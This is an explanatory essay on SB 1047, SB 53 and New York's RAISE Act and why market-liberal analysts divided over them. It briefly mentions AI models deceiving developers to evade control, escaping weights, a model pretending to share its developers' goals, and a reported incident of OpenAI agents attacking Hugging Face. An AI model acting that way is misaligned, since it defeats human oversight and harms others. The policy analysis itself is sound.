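# Why market-liberal critics of SB 1047 divided over frontier AI transparency laws

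## SB 1047, its veto and its market-liberal critics

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to guard against catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and identified them mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

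Safety advocates, who want legal duties on AI developers to prevent catastrophes, supported SB 1047. Its opponents included policy writers who start from a presumption against regulation. Here, "market-liberal analysts" covers all of these writers, whether they call themselves libertarians, classical liberals or friends of innovation. They all opposed the bill in 2024, but for different reasons. Those differences led them to disagree in 2025, when California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, both narrower laws. Some accepted or praised the new laws, while others continued to object.

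### What the bill required

Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Its early text centered on a "positive safety determination". As legislative staff explained in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A capability was hazardous if it could enable any of the following in a way that would be significantly harder without the model: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage; the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; or threats of comparable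 severity.

A developer that could make the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Other developers could still train a model, but they needed strong cybersecurity, a "kill switch", a written safety protocol and compliance with guidance from several bodies. After training, they had to test the model to see whether they could now make the determination. They could not start training or release the model if an unreasonable risk of disaster remained.

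Wiener changed the bill repeatedly. According to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, the June amendments narrowed it to very large models and clarified who was liable for modified versions. The larger changes came in August, after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent the legislature a list of demands. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes that last round. The table compares the March text with the version that reached the governor. In the table, "fine-tuning" means further training of a finished model on new data.

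| | March 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP, or of similar performance | Above 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training computation; also large fine-tuned versions costing over $10 million |
| Core duty | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or train under added safeguards | Take reasonable care against unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Assurance to the state | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
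| Safety protocol | Goes to the state | Goes to the attorney general and, with redactions, to the public |
| Shutdown capability | For the covered model | For models under the developer's control |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board |
| Outside audit | No yearly duty | Every year from 2026 |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of development cost, 30% for repeat violations | Up to 10% or 30% of the cost of training computation, only after harm or imminent risk |

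The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to put in place cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down, and a safety and security protocol before training. The protocol had to describe their tests in detail and the conditions under which they would shut the model down. Before release, developers had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers.

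In a dispute over "reasonable care", a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill therefore gave companies a reason to write a good protocol, in addition to requiring them to write one. This helped persuade Anthropic (2024), which told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that the company was not certain of this, and pointed to the attorney general's remaining power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

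By then some supporters were calling SB 1047 mainly a transparency bill. In *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast episode from late August, Labenz adopted that description from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and said the governor should sign the bill. The description fits the published protocols but not the rest of the bill. The final text still forbade developers to release a covered model, or put it to ordinary use, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

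### The analysts

These are the people and bodies whose verdicts matter most to the later split, with their positions at the time:

- **Dean Ball** wrote a first critique while at Stanford's Hoover Institution and moved during 2024 to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University; he later worked at the White House and then at the Foundation for American Innovation. "I would call myself a classical liberal", he told Labenz.
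- **Adam Thierer** was a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government.
- **Neil Chilson** was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and put his name to an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto.
- **Kevin Frazier** was an assistant professor of law at St. Thomas University when Newsom vetoed the bill, and later moved to the University of Texas.
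- **Reason Foundation** is a libertarian think tank.
- **TechFreedom** is a think tank for technology policy.

These critics have all published a judgment on at least one of the frontier AI laws, and they are generally reluctant to regulate. Frazier fits the group least well. He co-directed the Center for Law and AI Risk, said he sympathized with many of the safety advocates' arguments, and had long wanted a hotline through which AI workers could report dangers.

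Trade associations differ from think tanks because they speak for member companies, but the distinction was not always clear in 2024. R Street and TechFreedom signed a joint letter to Newsom with the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) presented it to the press as a "tech industry letter".

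### The case against the bill

In April 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen published a short statement by Ball, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. Ball wrote that the bill's purpose was to satisfy a small group of people who regard widespread AI as an existential risk, and then raised three objections.

Ball's first objection was that developers cannot promise what others will do with a general-purpose tool. He thought that if someone used GPT-4 to write a phishing email to a wastewater plant, this would "quite possibly" count against OpenAI. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had been required to promise, under threat of jail, that nobody would use their computers to commit a serious crime.

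Ball's word for the developer's duty, "guarantee", was too strong. The March text asked developers to exclude a hazardous capability "reasonably", and a developer that made an honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error promptly and stopped operating the model until it complied. A phishing email is also not an obvious case of harm that would be significantly more difficult without the model, since a person can write one unaided. *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, the February critique in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, contains a better version of the argument. Developers had to make the determination before training, when they cannot forecast every capability that a model will acquire. A cyberattack's success also depends on the target's defenses, which a developer knows very little about.

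The second objection concerned open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut a user off. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither, and users can remove the safety training. Ball concluded that the bill could make it nearly impossible to release open models at the frontier.

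Ball's third complaint was about the bill's premise. He called its references to models that commit crimes autonomously and to weights that "escape" from data centers "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, but the bill's text said $500 million, so it was aimed at rarer and larger events than he suggested.

R Street and the other signers of the August letter had a different main objection. In *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (R Street Institute, 2024), they acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith but argued that no such amendment could fix the bill's fundamental problem, which was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They thought the state should punish people who do harm with AI and leave the makers of the tool alone. They also called the harms "entirely theoretical",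 citing research that found language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. At most, that finding applied to the models available at the time, while the bill was concerned with later ones.

### Which objections the amendments met

The complaint about guarantees lost most of its force after amendments removed the perjury clause and the positive safety determination and adopted "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. Ball told Labenz that the bill was "very much improved". His remaining worry was vagueness, because nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a frontier model or how much help from a model would count as "materially enabling" a crime. He imagined an ambitious prosecutor bringing a novel case after a cyberattack, with little evidence of what the attacker had asked the model to do, and a single judge setting the national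 standard on that basis.

Calvin, who took part in the same conversation, replied that negligence law already requires everyone, including AI companies, to take reasonable care. Ball answered that courts have rarely held software makers to that duty, partly because software licenses tend to waive liability, and that nobody could know whether courts would treat AI differently. Both could be right, since the duty may already have existed in law, but a statute that spelled it out for AI developers would still have made them more likely to be held liable in practice.

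The amendments partly met the objections about open models. A developer no longer had to be able to shut down copies outside its control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning took on the duties of a developer. The original developer remained answerable for modifications that cost less, as nearly all do. As Calvin pointed out, it had to show only that it had taken reasonable care, and only where its model had materially contributed to the harm; it was not strictly liable for what others did with the model. Ball still doubted that much more capable open models could exist under the bill. He was probably right about the most dangerous of them, but Wiener meant to prevent the release of models that would pose an unreasonable risk once users had removed their safeguards.

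The revisions to the bill did not address the third objection. The final text still listed the "escape" of model weights as a safety incident and autonomous crime as a critical harm. Redrafting could not have resolved the objection, because Ball disagreed with the forecast behind the bill. When asked whether everything depended on how powerful AI would become and how soon, he agreed that this was "the fundamental question" for him. He thought that regulating models themselves, instead of people's conduct, was a radical break with the way America treats software, and he had not yet seen evidence of progress fast enough to justify it.

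Calvin thought the bill made sense whether or not the forecast came true. He said that when a new virus appears, it would be a mistake to shut down society at once but not to start work on a vaccine, and he likened publishing safety plans and protecting whistleblowers to the vaccine work. He also warned that if nothing modest passed now, frightened officials would later do something drastic, hastily and in secret. Ball conceded that this was the major trade-off of his own position, and added that a simplified version of SB 1047, enacted by Congress, could "basically get the job done" for the next few years.

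That concession separates Ball from the signers of the August letter. By the end of the summer, he opposed the bill because of the vagueness of its standard, the state of the evidence and his distrust of California as a national regulator, all of which could change. The signers objected in principle to regulating model developers, so they would object just as much to a better-drafted bill aimed at those developers.

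Funding is a rival explanation for who took which side. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on reducing AI risk, has given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. Google has disclosed support for R Street, TechFreedom and the Mercatus Center. This funding has no bearing on whether the arguments are sound, and the companies' positions did not follow simply from their interests: OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic leaned towards it, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, supported it. Calvin recalled that in May many critics had described the bill as OpenAI's scheme to shut out competitors, and that none of them retracted this when OpenAI opposed it. Funding might help to explain why the critics were united in 2024, but it could explain their later split only if the analysts who accepted the new laws were funded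 differently from those who did not.

### The veto

Newsom's reasons for the veto differed from the critics'. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill classified models by cost and computation and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law based on size could give the public "a false sense of security". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he expressly rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence.

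In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast recorded within days of the veto, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) found Newsom's veto message hard to follow. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had criticized the bill, said that complaining that the bill covers only the biggest models is an argument for regulating more models. Ball, also a guest, saw contradictions too but thought Newsom had a point about thresholds. OpenAI had just released its o1 models, which gain much of their ability from computation spent answering a question and little from extra size. These models led the benchmarks but seemed to fall below the bill's threshold.

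The critics disagreed about what should follow the veto. The R Street Institute welcomed it as "policy pragmatism" and urged legislators to look for provable risks in particular applications of AI, which it thought existing agencies and the courts could mostly handle. The focus on applications in Newsom's message alarmed Ball, who foresaw separate AI rules for dentists, builders and plumbers, written before anyone knew how they would use the technology. Some members of Congress had called the matter a federal one, and Frazier challenged them to produce a federal bill. Ball still opposed SB 1047 but thought it was worth keeping the requirement that frontier companies publish their safety plans. He called this "just a good idea in general for the industry" and said lawmakers should try transparency before anything more ambitious.

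Newsom convened a group of experts to work out what should replace the bill, and they reported in June 2025. By then Wiener was carrying SB 53. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new bill as "narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency.

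## What makes a frontier AI law transparency-only

SB 53's official title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, it too put the main duties under a heading about transparency, but one of them was a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Headings are therefore a poor guide to what a law does. It is safer to sort the duties themselves, which fall into six kinds:

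- **Publish a framework.** The developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and puts the document, its safety framework, on its website.
- **Follow the framework.** The developer does what the document describes.
- **Make no false statements.** The developer does not mislead the public or the state about the risks of its models or how it handles them.
- **Report incidents.** The developer tells a public authority about specified safety failures within a set time.
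- **Meet a reasonableness standard.** The developer satisfies a general test such as "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk", which officials and courts must interpret.
- **Refrain from release.** The developer keeps a model off the market if it is too dangerous.

A transparency-only law requires developers to publish and report their safety practices truthfully. It doesn't set a safety standard or prohibit the release of any model. A careless company could in principle comply by describing its carelessness accurately, but under a reasonableness standard it would be liable even if it had been candid. SB 1047 was not transparency-only because it had both a reasonableness standard and a release ban.

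### The duty to follow one's own framework

The duty to follow the framework is hard to classify as a transparency rule. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and a developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This duty regulates conduct, because a company that publishes everything required and tells no lies can still owe a penalty for skipping a test its framework called for.

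The rule against false statements only partly overlaps with the duty to follow the framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to retest its models every three months, intends to do so, and then misses a round because half the testing team has left. The promise was lawful, because SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. But the company still failed to comply with its framework, and the act has no good-faith exception for that.

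There are two reasons to count the duty to follow a published plan as transparency. First, readers learn little about what a company does from a plan it doesn't have to follow. Second, the company writes the plan. California prescribes ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow and the security of model weights, but it sets no level for any of them. The company may also rewrite its plan at any time if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. By contrast, a company cannot lower a "reasonable care" standard by its own decision.

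However, a company that writes "we will not release a model above this threshold" has imposed a release ban on itself, which the attorney general can enforce with fines. Companies that foresee this have a motive to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

A law that requires developers to comply with their own safety frameworks still counts as transparency-only as long as developers decide what the frameworks contain. If a state required every framework to include a minimum safeguard, the duty to comply would become a safety standard. SB 53 is transparency-only by this test, though it requires more than disclosure.

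### How the working group's report led to SB 53

In June 2025, Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a report that set out principles favoring public disclosure, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside assessment of models, but endorsed no bill. SB 53, which Wiener introduced in January, at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. After the report, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

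Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. In the law's findings, the legislature credited the group with "sound principles for policy" and cited the group's report as evidence of advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

The act followed the group's advice least on outside assessment. One version of the bill recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passage. They also softened the description of the framework. Developers at first had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but the final text requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic. An earlier version would have let the attorney general update a key definition, but under the final act a state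 department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Safety advocates continued to support the bill through these changes. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and the first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Newsom called the new act a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

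### What SB 53 requires

The act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

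Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer needs to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can report that. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

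Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering catastrophic harm that has already happened and death or injury that results from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights. An incident that harms no one counts only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state therefore learns of most near misses only if a developer volunteers them or an employee reports them. The act protects staff responsible for safety who report them.

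Only large developers face the civil penalty, so smaller ones must publish and report but face no fine if they don't. No operative section requires reasonable care, which remains only in a finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### RAISE as New York's legislature passed it

Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's bill, which the legislature passed on June 12, 2025, before SB 53 had taken its final form. The bill, as recorded in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. They had to write, implement and publish a safety framework, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

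They also had to have "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and a separate subdivision forbade them to deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court for an injunction.

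This version of RAISE contained all six kinds of duty, so it was not transparency-only. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the release ban first among the differences between the New York and California bills and labeled it "strict liability". The label is partly right, because a developer could break the ban without knowing of the danger. But the ban applied only if the risk was unreasonable, and deciding that would have required the sort of judgment a court makes in a negligence case.

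### How Hochul moved RAISE towards California

A New York governor can renegotiate a bill after the legislature has passed it. Once the governor and legislative leaders agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes a second one, called a chapter amendment, to make the changes. According to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*, Governor Kathy Hochul has often used chapter amendments.

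In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews describes pressure from the technology industry on one side and from sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails on the other. Hochul signed RAISE on December 19, 2025, after reaching an agreement to amend it. She wrote in her signing memorandum, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She presented the result as a "unified benchmark" with California. Lawmakers introduced the amending bill on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

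The amendment repealed the whole June article and replaced it with a new one, much of it in California's words. The last column of the table describes the new article.

| | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes, on ten topics | Yes | Yes, on the same ten topics, "in detail" |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes ("implement") | Yes |
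| Make no false statements | Yes, with a good-faith exception | Yes, if made knowingly | Yes, with a good-faith exception |
| Report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Reasonableness standard | No | Yes | No |
| Release ban | No | Yes, for "unreasonable risk" | No, but a developer must register first |
| Outside audit | No | No | No |
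| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million; injunctions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Rulemaking power | Only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports | None | General power to implement the law, including new reporting and publication duties |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

### What survived the amendment

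The new article, which the New York State Senate publishes, drops both the ban on releasing a model because of the risk it poses and the duty to install "appropriate safeguards". The only remaining condition on release is administrative. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of a new oversight office. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the article does not list safety information among its contents. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business of this size.

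An earlier version of the bill, also on the New York State Senate's site, required a yearly third-party audit and barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers. The version that the legislature passed in June had neither provision, so the audit duty was already gone when Hochul's negotiations removed the release ban.

New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days, but the amendment narrowed what developers have to report. The June text counted the theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own initiative as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended law uses California's narrow definition. New York will therefore receive reports of the same small set of events sooner than California, but will miss many that the June version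 would have covered.

In a few places the amendment widened the law. The threshold for mass casualties fell from 100 people to more than 50. Under the June text, a developer was responsible for harm done by someone else only if its activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm and the other person's conduct was a "probable consequence" of those activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the new wording drops both conditions. The model now only has to "materially contribute" to the harm.

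The largest remaining difference from California is the rulemaking power given to the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may add reporting and publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. A transparency-only law may contain such requirements, and the article gives the office no express power to set safety standards or block releases. RAISE as amended is therefore transparency-only too, though the office could require more disclosure without another vote in the legislature.

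The office has begun work. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that its deputy director will be Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company. By mid-November the office had opened registration and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

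### A worked example

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue last year has just trained a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the legal threshold, at a computing cost of $150 million. (The cost matters only for the June version of RAISE.) Before release, its testers find that the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people.

Under SB 53, the developer must first follow its own framework for a model with this capability. It does not have to report the finding as an incident, since nobody has been hurt and the model has not escaped control or deceived anyone. The quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services covers risks from internal use, so it would probably not include a test of what outside customers might do with the model. The public would learn of the result on the day of release, from the summary in the transparency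 report. The developer could redact details to protect public safety if it described what kind of material it had removed and why.

The developer may release the model unless its framework forbids this. If the framework requires safeguards that the developer has not installed, releasing the model could bring a penalty of up to $1 million for that violation, or 0.05% of its revenue. The developer could also weaken the framework first. It has 30 days to publish a change, so the law's text seems to allow it to release the model before anyone outside the company has read the new version. It could not lawfully tell the public that the model had passed its tests.

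Under RAISE as passed in June 2025, the developer would have had to install appropriate safeguards and then assess whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If it was, the developer could not have released the model or used it in its own business, because "deploy" included internal use except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A developer that reliably blocked questions about pathogens and monitored customers' accounts might have had a good case for release. The case would have been much weaker if it planned to publish the weights.

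The developer could still have argued that mass murder by a customer was foreseeable but not probable. An attack by a customer counted only if it was a reasonably foreseeable and "probable" consequence of the developer's activities, and a court would have had to decide how to apply those words to a small risk of catastrophe. If the developer lost, it would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation (0.5% of its revenue) and an injunction, which would probably have hurt it more.

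**Under RAISE as amended**, the developer must register and pay its share of the office's costs. Otherwise, its position is close to the one in California. It must follow its framework and publish a summary of the test result when it releases the model, but it does not have to file an incident report. It may release the model unless its own framework forbids it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

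SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act leave duties under other laws intact, so families of the victims of an attack could still sue a developer for negligence over conduct these acts permit. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both of which predate SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had inadequate safeguards and deceived the public about safety. A state with a transparency-only statute can thus still challenge how a developer behaves, but only under laws written without frontier models in mind.

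### Which RAISE Act a verdict concerns

In the example, the June version of RAISE could have stopped the release, but the amendments removed that power. A market-liberal analyst who condemned RAISE in the summer or autumn of 2025 was judging the earlier bill, which had a reasonableness standard and a release ban. The law that takes effect in January 2027 has neither, and its fines are a tenth as high. The same analyst could consistently have favored SB 53, so one analyst's condemnation of the earlier RAISE bill and another's approval of SB 53 do not show that the two disagreed about transparency.

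Readers could easily mistake the June text of RAISE for current law. AGORA's entry gives that text, marks it as enacted on December 19, 2025 and mentions the ban on dangerous deployments in its summary, but doesn't show that New York has since replaced the whole article. The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, about a week before Hochul signed the amendment. On a literal count, the ban was therefore in effect for a few days in March 2026.

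Earlier judgments still apply where they rest on something both versions share. Analysts who objected to the phrase "unreasonable risk" had reason to change position in December 2025, but those who thought that no state should regulate frontier models, or that computation is the wrong way to identify them, did not.

SB 53 may soon stop being a transparency-only law. In November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety and security standards, mandatory independent auditors, a 48-hour deadline for most incident reports and a power to shut down AI agents in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The shorter deadline alone wouldn't change the kind of law SB 53 is, but binding safety standards would, and analysts who accepted the act because it lacked them would have to reassess it.

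## The argument that disclosure supplies missing knowledge

The main argument for an opponent of SB 1047 to accept a narrower law is that outsiders know far too little about what the leading AI companies are building. This argument predates SB 53. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo made it in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, published in Time in October 2024, a few weeks after SB 1047 was vetoed. Kokotajlo had worked on policy research at OpenAI for about two years and left in April 2024, having lost hope that the company would handle highly capable AI responsibly. He had supported SB 1047, and he and Ball wrote that they still disagreed about it.

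### The steps of the argument

The article is short and runs its steps together. Taken apart, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how far AI will advance. Forecasts for the next decade run from an invention on the scale of word processing, through one like the smartphone or the internet, to machines smarter and more generally capable than people. Developers train neural networks and do not program them, so even they should expect surprises.
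2. A few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. Ball and Kokotajlo named OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, which by 2024 rarely published their most advanced research.
3. An uninformed public can err in two ways. It can pass "clueless laws that end up harming rather than helping", or it can do nothing when AI calls for a law.
4. Disclosure reduces this ignorance with less risk of harm than other regulation, and more people will support it.
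5. Governments should therefore seek disclosure before they tell developers how to build or release models.

The last step goes beyond the article, in which Ball and Kokotajlo called transparency "the key to making AI go well" without saying what should follow it. They disagreed about what should follow in a joint interview with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Ball thought companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years and disclosure would help this go well. Kokotajlo wanted rules that moved decisions from the companies to the government. He said that if lawmakers could mandate only one thing, it should be transparency, because an informed society could later regulate more competently.

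The argument depends on the claim that insiders know more than the public, because publication can only reveal what insiders know. Someone who is merely unsure about AI might as reasonably favor waiting, or strict precautionary regulation, as disclosure. Some questions have no answer inside the companies either. Kokotajlo said that the closest thing he knew of to an OpenAI plan for aligning human-level AI (making it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) was a two- or three-page appendix to a research paper. Almost everyone he had asked expected it to fail. Disclosure would have shown the public that no working plan existed, though it could not have supplied one.

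Ball and Kokotajlo also had a worry about power that doesn't depend on whether better information produces better laws. They feared that companies might build world-changing systems in near secrecy, with only their own staff and perhaps senior officials knowing about them. They thought this would be incompatible with republican government.

### The four measures and what SB 53 did with them

Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures. SB 53 contains weaker forms of two, safety cases and whistleblower protection, and leaves out the other two.

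Under the first proposal, the public would hear when a company observed a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, in a model still in development. The announcement would not explain how the company had achieved the capability, and the AI Safety Institute, a federal body, could make the announcement without naming the company. Ball told Labenz that companies would also have to publish their safety plans. That supporting requirement became the central duty of SB 53, which does not require the announcement. By Ball's account, the August 2025 draft still required developers to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The final definition of an incident doesn't include crossing a threshold, so the public will normally learn of a dangerous capability when the company releases the model.

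The second measure concerned model specifications, documents in which a developer sets out how its model should behave and which principle prevails when two conflict. A specification lets users tell a fault from intended behavior and helps outside researchers find mistakes in the design. Kokotajlo gave the example of Google's Gemini, whose hidden instructions had led it to add racial diversity to pictures when users had not asked for it. People found this funny in 2024, but he thought the same practice would be terrifying if everyone relied on far more capable systems and only a few executives knew the systems' instructions. SB 53 requires developers to state a model's intended uses, which is much less than a specification.

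The third measure concerns safety cases, in which a developer explains why its model will behave as intended, or at least why it won't cause a catastrophe. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish these, with redactions, so that scientists and the public could criticize them. The documents would not need a regulator's approval. Kokotajlo thought a paragraph would have been enough for GPT-4, which was too weak to do anything catastrophic. He expected the documents to grow as models improved, because the public would ask harder questions and the company's press office would go to its researchers for answers. He also wanted to make public a debate he remembered from OpenAI's cafeteria, about whether training might produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Some colleagues took the danger seriously, some expected to solve it later and some found it silly.

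SB 53 comes fairly close to this measure by requiring summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. But a developer doesn't have to argue that its model is safe, and it might satisfy the law by listing tests and scores without explaining why the scores should reassure anyone.

The fourth measure, which Ball called essential, was whistleblower protection. If no government auditor checks whether a company follows its published plan, employees have to report when it doesn't. The article recommended starting with the protections in the last version of SB 1047. In early September 2025, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described a version of SB 53 that also covered contractors and other outside collaborators. The final act protects staff responsible for safety. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that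 late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Lawmakers had also removed the yearly audit, which left the bill more dependent on the insiders whose protection they weakened.

### Ball's verdicts on SB 53 and RAISE

Ball gave his fullest assessment of RAISE and SB 53 on August 21, 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*. By then New York's legislature had passed RAISE, while SB 53 was still a draft. He approved of both, with reservations. They required the transparency he had been advocating, and he considered them entity-based regulation, which places duties on a kind of company rather than a kind of model. He had defended that approach in a paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan. Developers would write their own safety protocols without needing official approval, and the state would hold them to what they wrote, so Ball called the bills "pseudoregulatory". He also hoped they would give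 the United States a lighter standard to promote abroad in place of the European Union's Code of Practice.

He had five worries:

- The bills tied policy to biological, cyber and similar risks that were not the main harms people were experiencing from AI.
- Later legislatures could easily turn the duty to describe safety measures into a duty to adopt particular ones.
- The definition of a safety incident was so broad that it might produce a flood of reports about models deceiving their developers.
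- Audits might turn the protocols into box-ticking.
- The bills assumed that frontier developers make purely digital systems, though by 2030 they might be making robots.

Lawmakers largely addressed two of these worries before Newsom signed SB 53. They deleted the audit requirement, and the final text counts deception as an incident only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, close to the wording Ball had suggested. The worry about later legislatures remained, and California's debate in November 2026 over binding standards showed that it was justified.

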